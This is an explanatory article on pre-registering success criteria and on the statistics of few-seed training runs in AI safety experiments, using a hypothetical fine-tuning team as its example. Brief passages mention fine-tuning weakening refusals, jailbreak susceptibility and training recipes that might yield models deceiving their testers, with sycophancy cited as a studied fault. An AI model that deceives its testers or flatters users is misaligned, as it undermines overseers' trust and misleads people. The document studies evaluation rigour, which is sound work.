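# Pre-registered success criteria for machine-learning safety experiments with few seeds

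## What a pre-registered success criterion fixes

A pre-registered success criterion is a written rule, dated before an experiment begins, that states which results will count in favour of a claim. Medical researchers have long registered their trials in advance, psychologists took up the practice more recently, and machine-learning researchers have come to it late. Such a criterion matters most when a team can repeat an experiment only a few times. In much AI safety research, a team trains a language model two to five times, changing only the random seed, and reports an effect.

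### A gap of four points

Suppose a team wants to keep a language model safe through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a developer's own task. Fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless, so the team tries mixing 500 curated safety examples into the data. It trains three models this way and three baseline models with 500 randomly drawn ordinary examples instead. It then gives all six models the same 440 harmful requests and records the percentage each one fulfils. The baseline models fulfil 74, 79 and 81 per cent, and the models trained with safety examples fulfil 71, 73 and 78 per cent. The means are 78 and 74, so the safety examples appear to cut harmful answers by four percentage points.

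The team is hypothetical, but real scores do vary this much between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models with five seeds per setting and tested them on the 440 requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. In the most extreme case, the same recipe could give a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

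Each time the team trains a model in its experiment is a *run*, and the three runs that share a recipe form an *arm*. Runs within an arm differ in their *seed*, the number from which the program generates its random choices, such as the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Runs with the same seed can still produce different models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, pretrained one model twice more from its original seed on their own hardware. On individual prompts, the new models agreed with the original only slightly more than a model from a different seed did.

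The *seed spread* is the standard deviation of the score across runs that differ only in their seed. It is about 3.6 points in both of the team's arms. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured it for a Greek reasoning benchmark by training one configuration three times. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between recipes that were smaller than the range of these scores.

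A standard deviation measures how widely single runs scatter. The *standard error* measures how precisely the average of a few runs estimates the recipe's long-run mean, and unlike the standard deviation, it shrinks as runs are added. For the team's three runs, it is about 2.1 points per arm and about 2.9 points for the gap between the arms. The same three runs can therefore be reported as "74 ± 3.6" using the standard deviation or "74 ± 2.1" using the standard error.

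*Sampling error*, by contrast, arises because the test contains a limited number of prompts. With 440 requests, one model's score would typically move by about two points if the team drew a fresh set of the same kind. With ten, it would move far more. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports a 95 per cent interval of 24 to 76 per cent for a refusal rate of 50 per cent on its ten-prompt test. Researchers who cannot pay for retraining sometimes measure the variation in a model's answers instead. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, did this for two trained models by drawing five answers to each prompt, and acknowledges that this is no substitute for training on several seeds.

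Confusing the two kinds of error can reverse a verdict. If the team treats the 1,320 answers in each arm as independent observations, a gap of four points would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If it treats the run as the unit, as it should, the gap would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, according to a standard t-test. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes the same mistake in network simulation, where a student measures a million packets in one run and reports a million observations.

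The *effect size* is the four-point gap. Some authors divide it by the seed spread, which gives 1.1 here. A *false positive* is a verdict that the remedy works when it does nothing; by convention, researchers accept this in 5 per cent of tests. *Power* is the probability that the rule detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. With three runs per arm, power is low for an effect this small. A *random baseline* is a comparison in which researchers replace the supposed cause with a random substitute or leave it out. The team's 500 randomly drawn examples serve as the baseline here. Both arms train on the same number of examples, so extra training alone cannot explain the gap.

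A random baseline also varies from draw to draw. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared disabling the language-model components its method had picked out with disabling others at random, using one random draw at first and then eight more. The draws agreed to within about a point in one model, but in another, a large effect seen in the random control turned out to be mostly seed variance.

### Choosing after the scores are in

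Suppose the team had six treated runs and reported the best three. If the remedy does nothing and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, this selection alone improves the treated mean by about 2.5 points on average, more than half of the observed gap. The selected seeds may also not keep their advantage on new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jordan that seeds with better scores on one test set did no better, on average, on a second. In its own experiments on certified robustness, a different property, seeds' advantages carried over much more strongly on one dataset than on another, so the size of the problem depends on the measure.

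Psychologists have names for such choices. *HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis that the data suggested as though it had come before them. The team would be HARKing if it noticed that its treated models produced less hate speech in particular and then wrote the paper about hate speech. *P-hacking* means searching through analyses until one of them passes the significance threshold. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) also describes *fishing*, in which a researcher keeps the hypothesis and changes the experiment, the reverse of HARKing.

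Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe how these habits appear in machine learning. A researcher tries several ideas on a benchmark and publishes the most promising, picks the metric or dataset afterwards, or searches over hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) until the wanted result appears. A team can also choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. If it saves five per run and tests each on two benchmarks, it has ten gaps to choose from. If the gaps were independent, the probability that at least one would pass a 5 per cent test by chance would be 40 per cent. They aren't, so the true probability is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent.

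Prompts multiply the options further. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran one simulated experiment on anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later estimates, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis choices. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher can settle on such a combination in good faith, since each choice in it is defensible.

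### What to settle before the first run

A criterion removes these choices only if it covers all of them. In the team's case that means seven decisions.

1. The outcome measure, down to the benchmark, the checkpoint, the sampling temperature and the judge that labels the answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows why the benchmark's name has to be there: one model, fine-tuned on school mathematics, ended up less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench and more harmful on another test, BeaverTails-Intent. Krishnamachari's advice is to pick one primary metric and to report the secondary ones whether or not they flatter the method.

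2. The number of seeds, and which seeds. Naming them stops a team from training ten models and reporting three. The plan for *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) named seeds 11 to 18 for its confirmatory runs and kept earlier exploratory runs apart. A small preliminary set of runs, a *pilot*, can supply an estimate of the seed spread as long as it stays out of the final test. The number needs a ceiling too, because a team that adds seeds until the result turns favourable will eventually find one that does it.

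3. The baseline, including how much effort goes into tuning it. The team might also send the original, untouched model through the evaluation at the start and at the end. If the score of this *frozen control* changes, something in the evaluation has changed.

4. The *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If the team decides beforehand that a remedy must cut harmful answers by at least five points to be worth its cost, an observed gap of four cannot count as success, whatever its statistical significance.

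5. The test and its threshold, with the run as the unit. One 2026 study of model compression, *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), set three runs of its method against three random rotations of the same weights and required a gap of 4.5 standard errors; it got 0.46. The safety team's gap is 1.4 standard errors.

6. The treatment of failed runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's 68.7 could pass for a failed run. Dropping it would shrink their standard deviation from 4.4 points to 0.1, which is why nobody should make that decision with the scores in view. The registration for *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of legal text classification, separates crashes from bad training: after a hardware fault the same seed gets up to two more attempts, and after a training failure the next unused backup seed takes its place.

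7. The verdict that each possible outcome brings. This is the *acceptance rule*, and it needs three answers (supported, not supported, inconclusive), because three runs per arm will often fail to detect an effect that exists. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a comparable third category, "unscoreable", for predictions whose measuring instrument failed its own validity check, and its rules forbid turning such a case into a pass or a fail later.

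The fourth decision is probably the hardest because the team must judge how much safety is worth having, which it can't learn from a pilot. For the others, the team writes down what it already intends to do.

### Registration, with and without reviewers

Pre-registration provides evidence of what researchers planned in advance. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes how researchers enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which timestamps the entry. They can keep it private until they publish. If circumstances force them to change the plan, they report the change, called a *deviation*, and the reason for it. Some registrations limit what researchers can claim after a deviation. Under the one for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a recorded deviation reduces every confirmatory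 claim to "descriptive only".

A *registered report* adds peer review before the experiment. Reviewers judge the question and the plan, and may ask for changes to the plan before accepting it. The journal then publishes the paper whether the result is positive or negative, which works against publication bias, the preference of journals for positive findings. Plain pre-registration does not guarantee publication or require anyone to check the plan, so a team can register a weak test and pass it. It is easier to arrange, though, because it needs only a third party willing to record the date, while a registered report needs qualified reviewers at the right time.

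Many machine-learning teams now commit the plan to a version-control repository, which logs every change to its files and so makes later edits visible. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, pass and fail criteria, prompts and judging scripts this way before data collection. The log is weaker evidence than an outside time stamp if only the research team holds the repository, because the team can rewrite a private log before publication.

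### From clinical trials to machine learning

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, originally to help recruit participants. According to Søgaard and colleagues, pre-registration in today's sense began in parapsychology in 1974, when Martin Johnson, an editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, asked experimenters to state their hypotheses and outline their experiments before starting. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Psychologists took up pre-registration during their field's replication crisis. The best-known figures from that crisis, which Vaccaro cites, come from a 2015 project that repeated published studies. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported significant results, compared with 36 per cent of the replications.

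Proposals for pre-registration in machine learning date from 2019. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, urged researchers to state hypotheses before collecting data and backed a workshop that would use the registered-report model, in which papers are reviewed and accepted before the experiments are run. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) found such prospective checks "utterly absent" from its field but considered it impractical to copy the epidemiologists' practice directly, because model development is exploratory by nature. ICCV, a computer-vision conference, hosted a workshop on pre-registration in 2019, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, did so in 2020 and 2021. The NeurIPS workshops used the word "pre-registration" for the registered-report model.

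Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing research in 2021 and found only four papers that mentioned pre-registration. They drafted questions that the field could use to build a form. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, tested a two-part form with six doctoral students. Researchers complete part A (problem, data, metrics, baselines) before training and part B after training but before using the test data. They list the random seeds in part B, which suits a prediction contest because the evidence comes from the test set. In an experiment like the safety team's, every trained model is a data point, so the seeds belong in part A.

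As of October 2025, no AI venue required pre-registration (*Reproducibility*, 2025). Many arXiv papers from 2026 nonetheless register criteria voluntarily, on subjects including compression, legal text and reasoning trajectories (*It's the Problem, Not the Path*, 2026). In safety research, Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions about jailbreaks before each experiment, and Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, registered a pilot on how the effort of correcting a model's faults grows with its size. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, he reports a growth exponent of 0.89, or 0.83 with two more seeds at the largest model size.

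## Statistical theory: what three, five or ten seeds can show

The safety team's four-point gap could easily have arisen by chance, and the team could have worked out beforehand that three runs per arm would probably be too few to tell. The gap that a test can detect depends on the number of runs and how much results vary between seeds, and a team can estimate both before training.

### Welch's t-test

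Welch's t-test divides the gap between two means by its standard error:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores in the two arms, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. For the team, t is 4 / 2.94, or 1.36. If the team knew the seed spread exactly, any t beyond 1.96 in either direction would be significant at the 5 per cent level. But it has to estimate the spread from the same few runs, and a handful of scores will sometimes lie close together by luck, which makes t large for no good reason. The test compensates with a higher threshold. How much higher depends on the *degrees of freedom*, roughly the amount of information left over for estimating the spread:

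df = (a + b)² / (a²/(n₁ − 1) + b²/(n₂ − 1)), where a = s₁²/n₁ and b = s₂²/n₂

Unlike Student's older test, Welch's does not assume that both arms have the same spread. With three runs per arm, its degrees of freedom range from 2 (when one arm contributes nearly all the variance) to 4 (when the arms vary equally), and the threshold for t falls from 4.30 to 2.78. The team's arms happen to vary equally, so the team needed a gap of 2.78 × 2.94, or 8.2 points. The 95 per cent interval around its result is 4 ± 8.2, so the safety examples might do anything from cutting harmful answers by twelve points to raising them by four.

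### How many seeds an effect needs

To plan an experiment, researchers turn the calculation round and ask how many runs would reveal an effect of a given size. The usual approximation for the number of runs per arm is:

n = 2 × (z for significance + z for power)² × (seed spread / effect)²

The z values from the normal distribution are 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5 per cent and 0.84 for 80 per cent power. The formula includes a factor of 2 because both arms vary. With these values it reduces to n = 15.7 × (seed spread / effect)². For a spread of 3.6 points and an effect of four, n is 12.8.

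That is slightly too few, because the formula treats the spread as known. The usual correction adds about one run per arm (a quarter of the squared significance value), which brings the team to 14. For very small n this correction is still too small, so the table below also gives exact values, which assume normally distributed scores and equal spreads.

| Seeds per arm | Smallest effect detectable at 80% power, simple formula (in seed spreads) | Exact value (in seed spreads) | Exact value in points, if the seed spread is 3.6 |
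|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.29 | 3.07 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 3.3 |

With three seeds per arm, the team had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 11-point effect and about an 18 per cent chance of detecting a true four-point effect.

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many seeds. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) calculates the number needed when the standard deviation across seeds is five points, as it was in Verma's own training runs on one or a few GPUs. A claimed gain of five points needs 16 seeds per arm, a gain of three points 44, and a gain of two points nearly 100. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in the field would not meet this requirement. He also warns against using the standard deviation across checkpoints in one run or across prompts in one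 evaluation, because neither measures how much results vary between runs.

The formula also shows a cheaper way to gain power, which is to reduce the spread. Verma found that training with weights compressed to four bits had about a third of the seed spread of the 16-bit version, and this cut the seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about seven. (He had earlier claimed, from a single seed, that the compressed version was just as good, and he withdrew that claim when he applied his own budget to it.)

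Sharing seeds between arms can also help. If matching runs in each arm start from the same weights and see the shared data in the same order, the team can analyse the three differences between paired runs, which cancels out any luck the two runs share. Krishnamachari recommends pairing wherever the design allows it, and his formula for pairs has no factor of 2. But three pairs leave only two degrees of freedom, so the threshold rises to 4.30. Pairing then narrows the interval only if the paired scores correlate at about 0.6 or more, which a team should check in a pilot.

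Three seeds are enough when the effect is much larger than the variation between seeds. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compares the held-out loss of a new language-model architecture with that of three alternatives, each trained from three seeds. A one-sided Welch's test gave p below 0.005 against all three. One of the three seeds was the run that had produced the headline result, so a strict registration would have treated it as a pilot and required a new run in its place.

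### The spread is itself a guess

All these calculations need a value for the seed spread, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the true spread after three runs extends from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate. The interval is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate after five runs, and 0.7 to 1.8 times after ten. The safety team can pool its two arms, which gives it as much information about the spread as five runs of one recipe. With an estimate of 3.6 points, the true spread could then be anywhere from 2.2 to 10.4 points, and the team could need anywhere from six to more than a hundred runs for a four-point effect.

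*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) gives a real example. Knopov had trained image models by two methods, with two runs each, and wanted to show that the methods performed equally well to within 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. From the spread among those four runs, the paper calculates that he would have needed 12 runs per method, with a 95 per cent range of 4 to 3,542 after allowing for uncertainty in the spread.

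Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) also point out in *How Many Random Seeds?* that a small pilot underestimates the standard deviation on average. With five runs, the average shortfall is only 6 per cent, but the estimate from an unlucky pilot can easily be 40 per cent too low. In their example, a researcher with the correct standard deviation would plan 17 seeds per arm, and one with the unlucky pilot's estimate would plan seven.

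They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most safety teams can manage for the whole experiment. Knopov and Shvai suggest a method that needs fewer pilot runs, which is to put an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance into the formula instead of the estimate itself. In their experiments this substantially reduced the number of undersized studies. It also leads to larger plans, and after a three-run pilot the plan may be too large to carry out, in which case the team at least knows that it can't promise 80 per cent power.

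### Five seeds each, p = 0.031, and no difference

Colas and his co-authors open their paper by comparing two well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. They trained each with five seeds to control Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 test episodes. Algo1 looked better than Algo2, and the 95 per cent intervals around their learning curves hardly overlapped. Welch's t-test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap gave an interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564 reward points, which excludes zero.

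The two algorithms were the same program, OpenAI's standard implementation of the DDPG algorithm, so the whole difference came from the seeds.

A test at the 5 per cent level should wrongly declare a difference in about one of every 20 comparisons of an algorithm with itself, so a single such error doesn't show that the test is faulty. To measure the error rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them at random, and counted how often each test declared the groups different. With five runs per group, the bootstrap did so about 10 per cent of the time. Welch's test did so somewhat more than 5 per cent of the time, which they attribute to scores that clustered around two values instead of one. They advise using Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 5 per cent.

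The bootstrap understates uncertainty with so few seeds. It draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed scores and uses the variation among those samples to measure uncertainty. With three scores, the variance of the resampled mean is on average a third too small. The bootstrap also doesn't raise its threshold for small samples, as the t-test does. For the safety team, a bootstrap interval would be little more than half as wide as the t interval.

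Authors disagree about how many runs the bootstrap needs. Krishnamachari uses it by default but finds it too optimistic below eight runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer set the minimum at 20 in their 2018 paper, then raised it to 50 in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) after simulating many more distributions. A team with three or five runs per arm falls below all of these minimums, so it should use the t interval.

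The t interval depends on scores being roughly normal, which they often aren't in reinforcement learning. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two algorithms with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32 per cent of the score distributions showed no significant departure from normality. With 100 runs a test will pick up some departures too mild to matter, but others were severe. On one task about 30 per cent of the runs failed outright while most of the others did well. Three seeds would miss a failure of that frequency about a third of the time, and the standard deviation would then be misleadingly small. Tanaka and Mahmood found much less variation in ordinary supervised learning, so their percentages may not carry over to fine-tuned language models, and three runs are too few to show whether they do.

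### Interval estimates from many tasks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should report intervals for the size of an effect instead of running significance tests. They object that a significance test forces a yes-or-no answer, that readers take "not significant" to mean "no effect", and that a trivial effect becomes significant with enough data.

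Their evidence comes from Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games on which most papers report three or five runs. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much between samples that stable conclusions required 50 to 100 runs. When they artificially raised an algorithm's scores, it took 25 runs for the median to reliably show a 25 per cent improvement and 100 runs to show a 10 per cent one.

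"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposes replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all scores, which ignores outliers but uses more of the data than the median. It also proposes a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples runs separately within each game and then combines the games. The resulting 95 per cent confidence intervals had close to their nominal coverage with about ten or more runs per game, but were still too narrow with three.

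Pooling works in this setting because each game needs its own training run. Three runs on each of 26 games produce 78 separately trained agents. A safety team that tests three fine-tuned models on 26 benchmarks still has only three models, and if one of them is unusually compliant, it will probably be so on many of the benchmarks. The team can use the stratified bootstrap only if it trains separate models for each stratum, such as three seeds for each of several base models.

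Agarwal and colleagues are right that readers learn more from the interval than from the p-value. A pre-registered criterion still has to produce a verdict, but a team can base that verdict on the interval, for example by requiring its lower end to exceed the smallest effect of interest.

### What a few runs cannot show under any analysis

A *permutation test* needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the safety examples have no effect, the labels "treated" and "baseline" are arbitrary, and all 20 ways of dividing the six scores into two groups of three are equally likely. The two most extreme divisions are the one in which every treated run beats every baseline run and the reverse. They make up two of the 20, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10, however wide the gap. The minimum falls to 0.029 with four runs per arm, which allow 70 divisions, and to 0.008 with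 five, which allow 252.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two versions of a model on four metrics, with three retraining seeds per version. Welch's test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008. An exact Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the scores, gave 0.10 on all four metrics. The two versions' scores did not overlap on any metric, but 0.10 is the lowest p-value this test can return with three runs per arm. The results differ because Welch's test assumes normality, which three runs per arm are too few to check. Without that assumption, a team needs at least four runs per arm to reach significance at 5 per cent.

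A team that commits to a direction in advance can count only the favourable division, which makes the minimum p-value one in 20, or 0.05. Three perfect runs then pass if the acceptance rule is "at most 0.05", but not if it is "below 0.05". Pairing raises the minimum, because the test can only swap the labels within each pair. Three pairs allow eight arrangements and a two-sided minimum of 0.25. Five pairs lower the minimum to 0.06, and it takes six to bring it below 0.05.

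In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm because they measured too many false positives. An exact permutation test cannot produce too many false positives when both arms follow the same distribution, so the cause is probably their implementation, which relabelled the scores at random instead of trying every way of dividing them between the arms.

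A few runs are even weaker evidence that something never happens. Suppose a team trains three models and none shows deceptive behaviour. If the training recipe produces the behaviour in a fraction q of runs, the probability of three clean runs is (1 − q)³, which stays above 5 per cent until q reaches 63 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the frequency is therefore 63 per cent, so the result is still compatible with a recipe that produces a deceptive model more often than not. The bound is 45 per cent after five clean runs and 26 per cent after ten. The team would need 59 clean runs to bring it below 5 per cent.

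*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, reports that after none of eight runs succeeded in one condition, the true success rate could still be as high as 37 per cent. This is the upper end of a two-sided interval. The one-sided bound used above would be 31 per cent.

The same caution applies to the claim that two recipes perform equally well. A non-significant difference doesn't establish it, because a weak test returns non-significant differences whether or not the recipes differ. An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Researchers fix a margin beforehand and claim equivalence only if the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference lies inside it. (The level is 90 because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5 per cent each.)

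The safety team's interval has a half-width of 6.3 points, so with a margin of five points the team could not have shown equivalence even if its two means had been identical. It would need about ten runs per arm for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence, even assuming that the remedy has no effect. Knopov's two runs per method gave about a 3 per cent chance. Under an acceptance rule with three verdicts, three runs per arm will therefore seldom justify "not supported" in the sense of "the effect is too small to matter", and most disappointing results will be inconclusive.

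### Why thousands of responses do not replace a second run

A run is expensive and a response is cheap, so it is tempting to make up for missing runs with a longer test. Knopov and Shvai show why this stops working. The variance of a run's measured score has two parts:

variance of one score = variance between seeds + sampling variance

When each run is scored on its own sample of test items, the variance of the difference between the mean scores of two arms with n runs each is 2 × (variance between seeds + sampling variance) / n. Adding test items to each run reduces only the sampling variance, while adding runs reduces the contribution of both.

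In the safety team's experiment, the scores in each arm have a variance of 13 (3.6 squared). If the team had drawn 440 fresh requests for each run, sampling would account for about 4.1 of that and real differences between the models for the other 8.9. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the gap is 2.9 points. Ten times as many requests would reduce it to 2.5, and an unlimited number to 2.4. Doubling the runs to six per arm, still with 440 requests each, would reduce it to 2.1. Six runs also lower the threshold for t from 2.78 to 2.23, so the half-width of the interval would fall from 8.2 points to 4.6. With three runs and unlimited requests, it would be 6.7.

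An analysis that resamples only the test items ignores the variance between seeds. Knopov and Shvai simulated pairs of training methods with no true difference and built 95 per cent intervals this way. Where the seeds varied most, the intervals contained the true value only about 53 per cent of the time. Adding runs did not help, because the intervals narrowed as the averages became more accurate. When Knopov and Shvai resampled the runs as well, coverage was 84 per cent with two runs per method and close to 95 per cent with five to eight.

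The two kinds of interval can lead to different conclusions on real data. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares four fine-tuned models on a text-similarity score, with three seeds each. Comparing outputs item by item distinguished most of the models from one another, including an 8-billion-parameter model from a 3-billion-parameter one that scored slightly lower. No difference on that score held up when the comparison used the variation between seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points, and the paper concludes that a gap of about one point between single runs cannot be interpreted.

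Extra runs also cannot show whether a result depends on the choice of test requests. Teams usually give every model the same test, as the safety team did, so the scores compare the recipes only on those 440 requests. If the safety examples happen to suit those requests, every seed will benefit, and the variation between seeds will not reveal it. Resampling the requests captures part of this uncertainty, but only other benchmarks can help establish whether this one resembles the harmful requests that real users send.

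### When one seed can be defended

One run is enough when the claim concerns one model. A developer testing a model before release wants to know about that model, not about others it might have trained from different seeds. The main uncertainty is then sampling error, which the developer should reduce by testing more prompts. One run can also show that a training recipe can produce a certain kind of model, such as one that deceives its testers, but it gives almost no information about how often the recipe does so.

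Verma defends using a single seed in such a case. He measured how many words a small, fast model could draft before the large model it assists rejected one. The result varied little between prompts and changed by only 1.6 percentage points across temperature settings, so he reported it from one seed with a margin of two points. He does not extend the argument to gains from training or claims that a method is stable, because those depend on how much results vary between seeds.

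Comparing two recipes with one run each is harder to defend, but possible if the seed spread is known from elsewhere. Suppose the safety team had measured a spread of 3.6 points over many earlier runs of the same recipe. A gap between two single runs would then have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 3.6, or about ten points, to be significant. The spread must come from the same outcome measure, because it can differ widely between measures even within one set of runs. For example, the three Greek reasoning models of Kirouane and Petrocheilos ranged over 7.7 points in accuracy, but all reasoned entirely in Greek. A single seed would have shown the language of reasoning reliably but given a poor estimate of accuracy.

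### Adding seeds until the result passes

In a second example, Colas and his co-authors (2018) compare two variants of DDPG that really do differ. With five seeds each, Welch's test gave p = 0.1. From the observed spread, they calculated a 51 per cent chance of missing a difference of that size and concluded that ten seeds would bring the risk below 20 per cent. (Their calculation is one-sided; the two-sided formula above gives 13 seeds.) With ten seeds, p was 0.0037.

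This is a sound way to plan an experiment, provided that the final test uses only new runs. If a team counts its first five runs among the ten, and would have stopped at five had they passed, it has two chances at a false positive. The error rate does not quite double, because the second test reuses the data from the first. With two equally spaced looks at the data, a nominal 5 per cent error rate becomes about 8 per cent, and with five looks it becomes about 14 per cent. If the team can keep adding seeds and retesting without limit, a false positive is certain, because a fluctuating average eventually crosses any fixed significance threshold.

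Medical researchers have the same problem with trials that they may need to stop early. They plan in advance when to look at the data, and at each look they use a threshold stricter than 0.05, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look, requiring p below 0.029 for two looks or below 0.016 for five. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is stricter at early looks than at later ones. With two looks, it requires p below about 0.005 at the first and below about 0.048 at the second. Pocock's rule makes early stopping easier, but it raises the maximum number of runs needed for the same power by about a tenth, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule raises it negligibly.

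Two planned looks at the data often make sense for a safety team with expensive runs. The team could register a first look at five runs per arm and a second at ten, then stop after the first if the effect is large, saving half the runs. The published thresholds assume large samples, so a team with so few runs should check its plan by simulation before registering it.

### Significant results from few seeds are too large

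Low power also means that studies that succeed tend to overestimate the effect. Suppose the safety examples cut harmful answers by four points. With three runs per arm and a seed spread of 3.6, a gap of four is not significant. To pass, the team needs a gap that is larger by chance, scores that are closer together by chance, or, usually, some of both. This happens in about 18 per cent of such experiments, and the observed gap in those averages about seven points, nearly twice the true effect.

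If many teams run the same experiment honestly and only the significant results are published, the published results will average seven points. With 14 runs per arm, which gives 80 per cent power, the significant results would average about 4.5 points.

A follow-up study planned around the exaggerated effect will have too few runs. A second team that entered the reported seven-point effect in the sample-size formula would plan five or six runs per arm. Because the true effect is four points, the team would have less than a 50% chance of confirming the finding.

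## Repeated training runs: how much safety results change with the seed

The safety team's seed spread of 3.6 points is invented. Researchers can measure a real one by repeating the same training recipe with new seeds. Few do, because each repetition takes as much compute as a new experiment. Those who have done so found spreads of several points on some measures and almost none on others.

### Ten identical runs and a significant difference

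In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control Half-Cheetah, the simulated robot that Colas and his co-authors also used. They ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they looked like the results of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016.

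That p-value needs some care because Henderson and colleagues averaged the test over the whole of training instead of applying it once to the final scores. An exact permutation test on five runs per group could not have given a p-value below 0.008. The paper also reports only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. That split shows that identical recipes can look significantly different. Colas and colleagues later provided better evidence of how often this happens by repeatedly drawing groups from 42 runs.

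Henderson and colleagues also found that the results of a baseline taken from another team's code can depend on which implementation is used. They ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same network design and five seeds each. On Half-Cheetah, the average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors between 140 and 317. Variation between seeds cannot plausibly explain the largest of these gaps, so a registration has to specify the version of the code as well as the algorithm.

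A single seed usually sets several random choices together. To separate their effects, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, changed one source of randomness at a time, with 200 training runs per source. They did this on five tasks in image recognition, language and biology. Resampling the dataset produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. When they repeated an automatic search for good hyperparameters 20 times, the scores varied on average about as much as they did with new initial weights.

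A team that changes only the initial weights and the data order therefore sees only part of the variation. The hypothetical safety team used the same 500 safety examples in all three treated runs, so the spread across its seeds leaves out any variation from drawing a different 500 from the same pool. If the team wants to recommend the method rather than just that set, it should draw new examples for every run. Drawing new examples doesn't itself require extra training, but the spread will probably grow, and the team would then need more runs for the same power.

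### What a "seed" changes

Safety papers use the word for at least four different things, and each supports a different claim.

| Seed | What it changes | What stays the same | What the results can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The wording of a trained model's answers | The model and the prompts | This model on these prompts |
| Test-construction seed | Random details of the prompts | The model | This model on tests built the same way |
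| Fine-tuning seed | The order of the fine-tuning data and any newly added weights | The base model | This fine-tuning recipe on this base model |
| Pretraining seed | The base model's initial weights and data order | The pretraining data and settings | The whole recipe, from pretraining onwards |

The resampled answers in *SHARD* belong in the first row. The method's win rate on 50 prompts varied by only a few points between draws.

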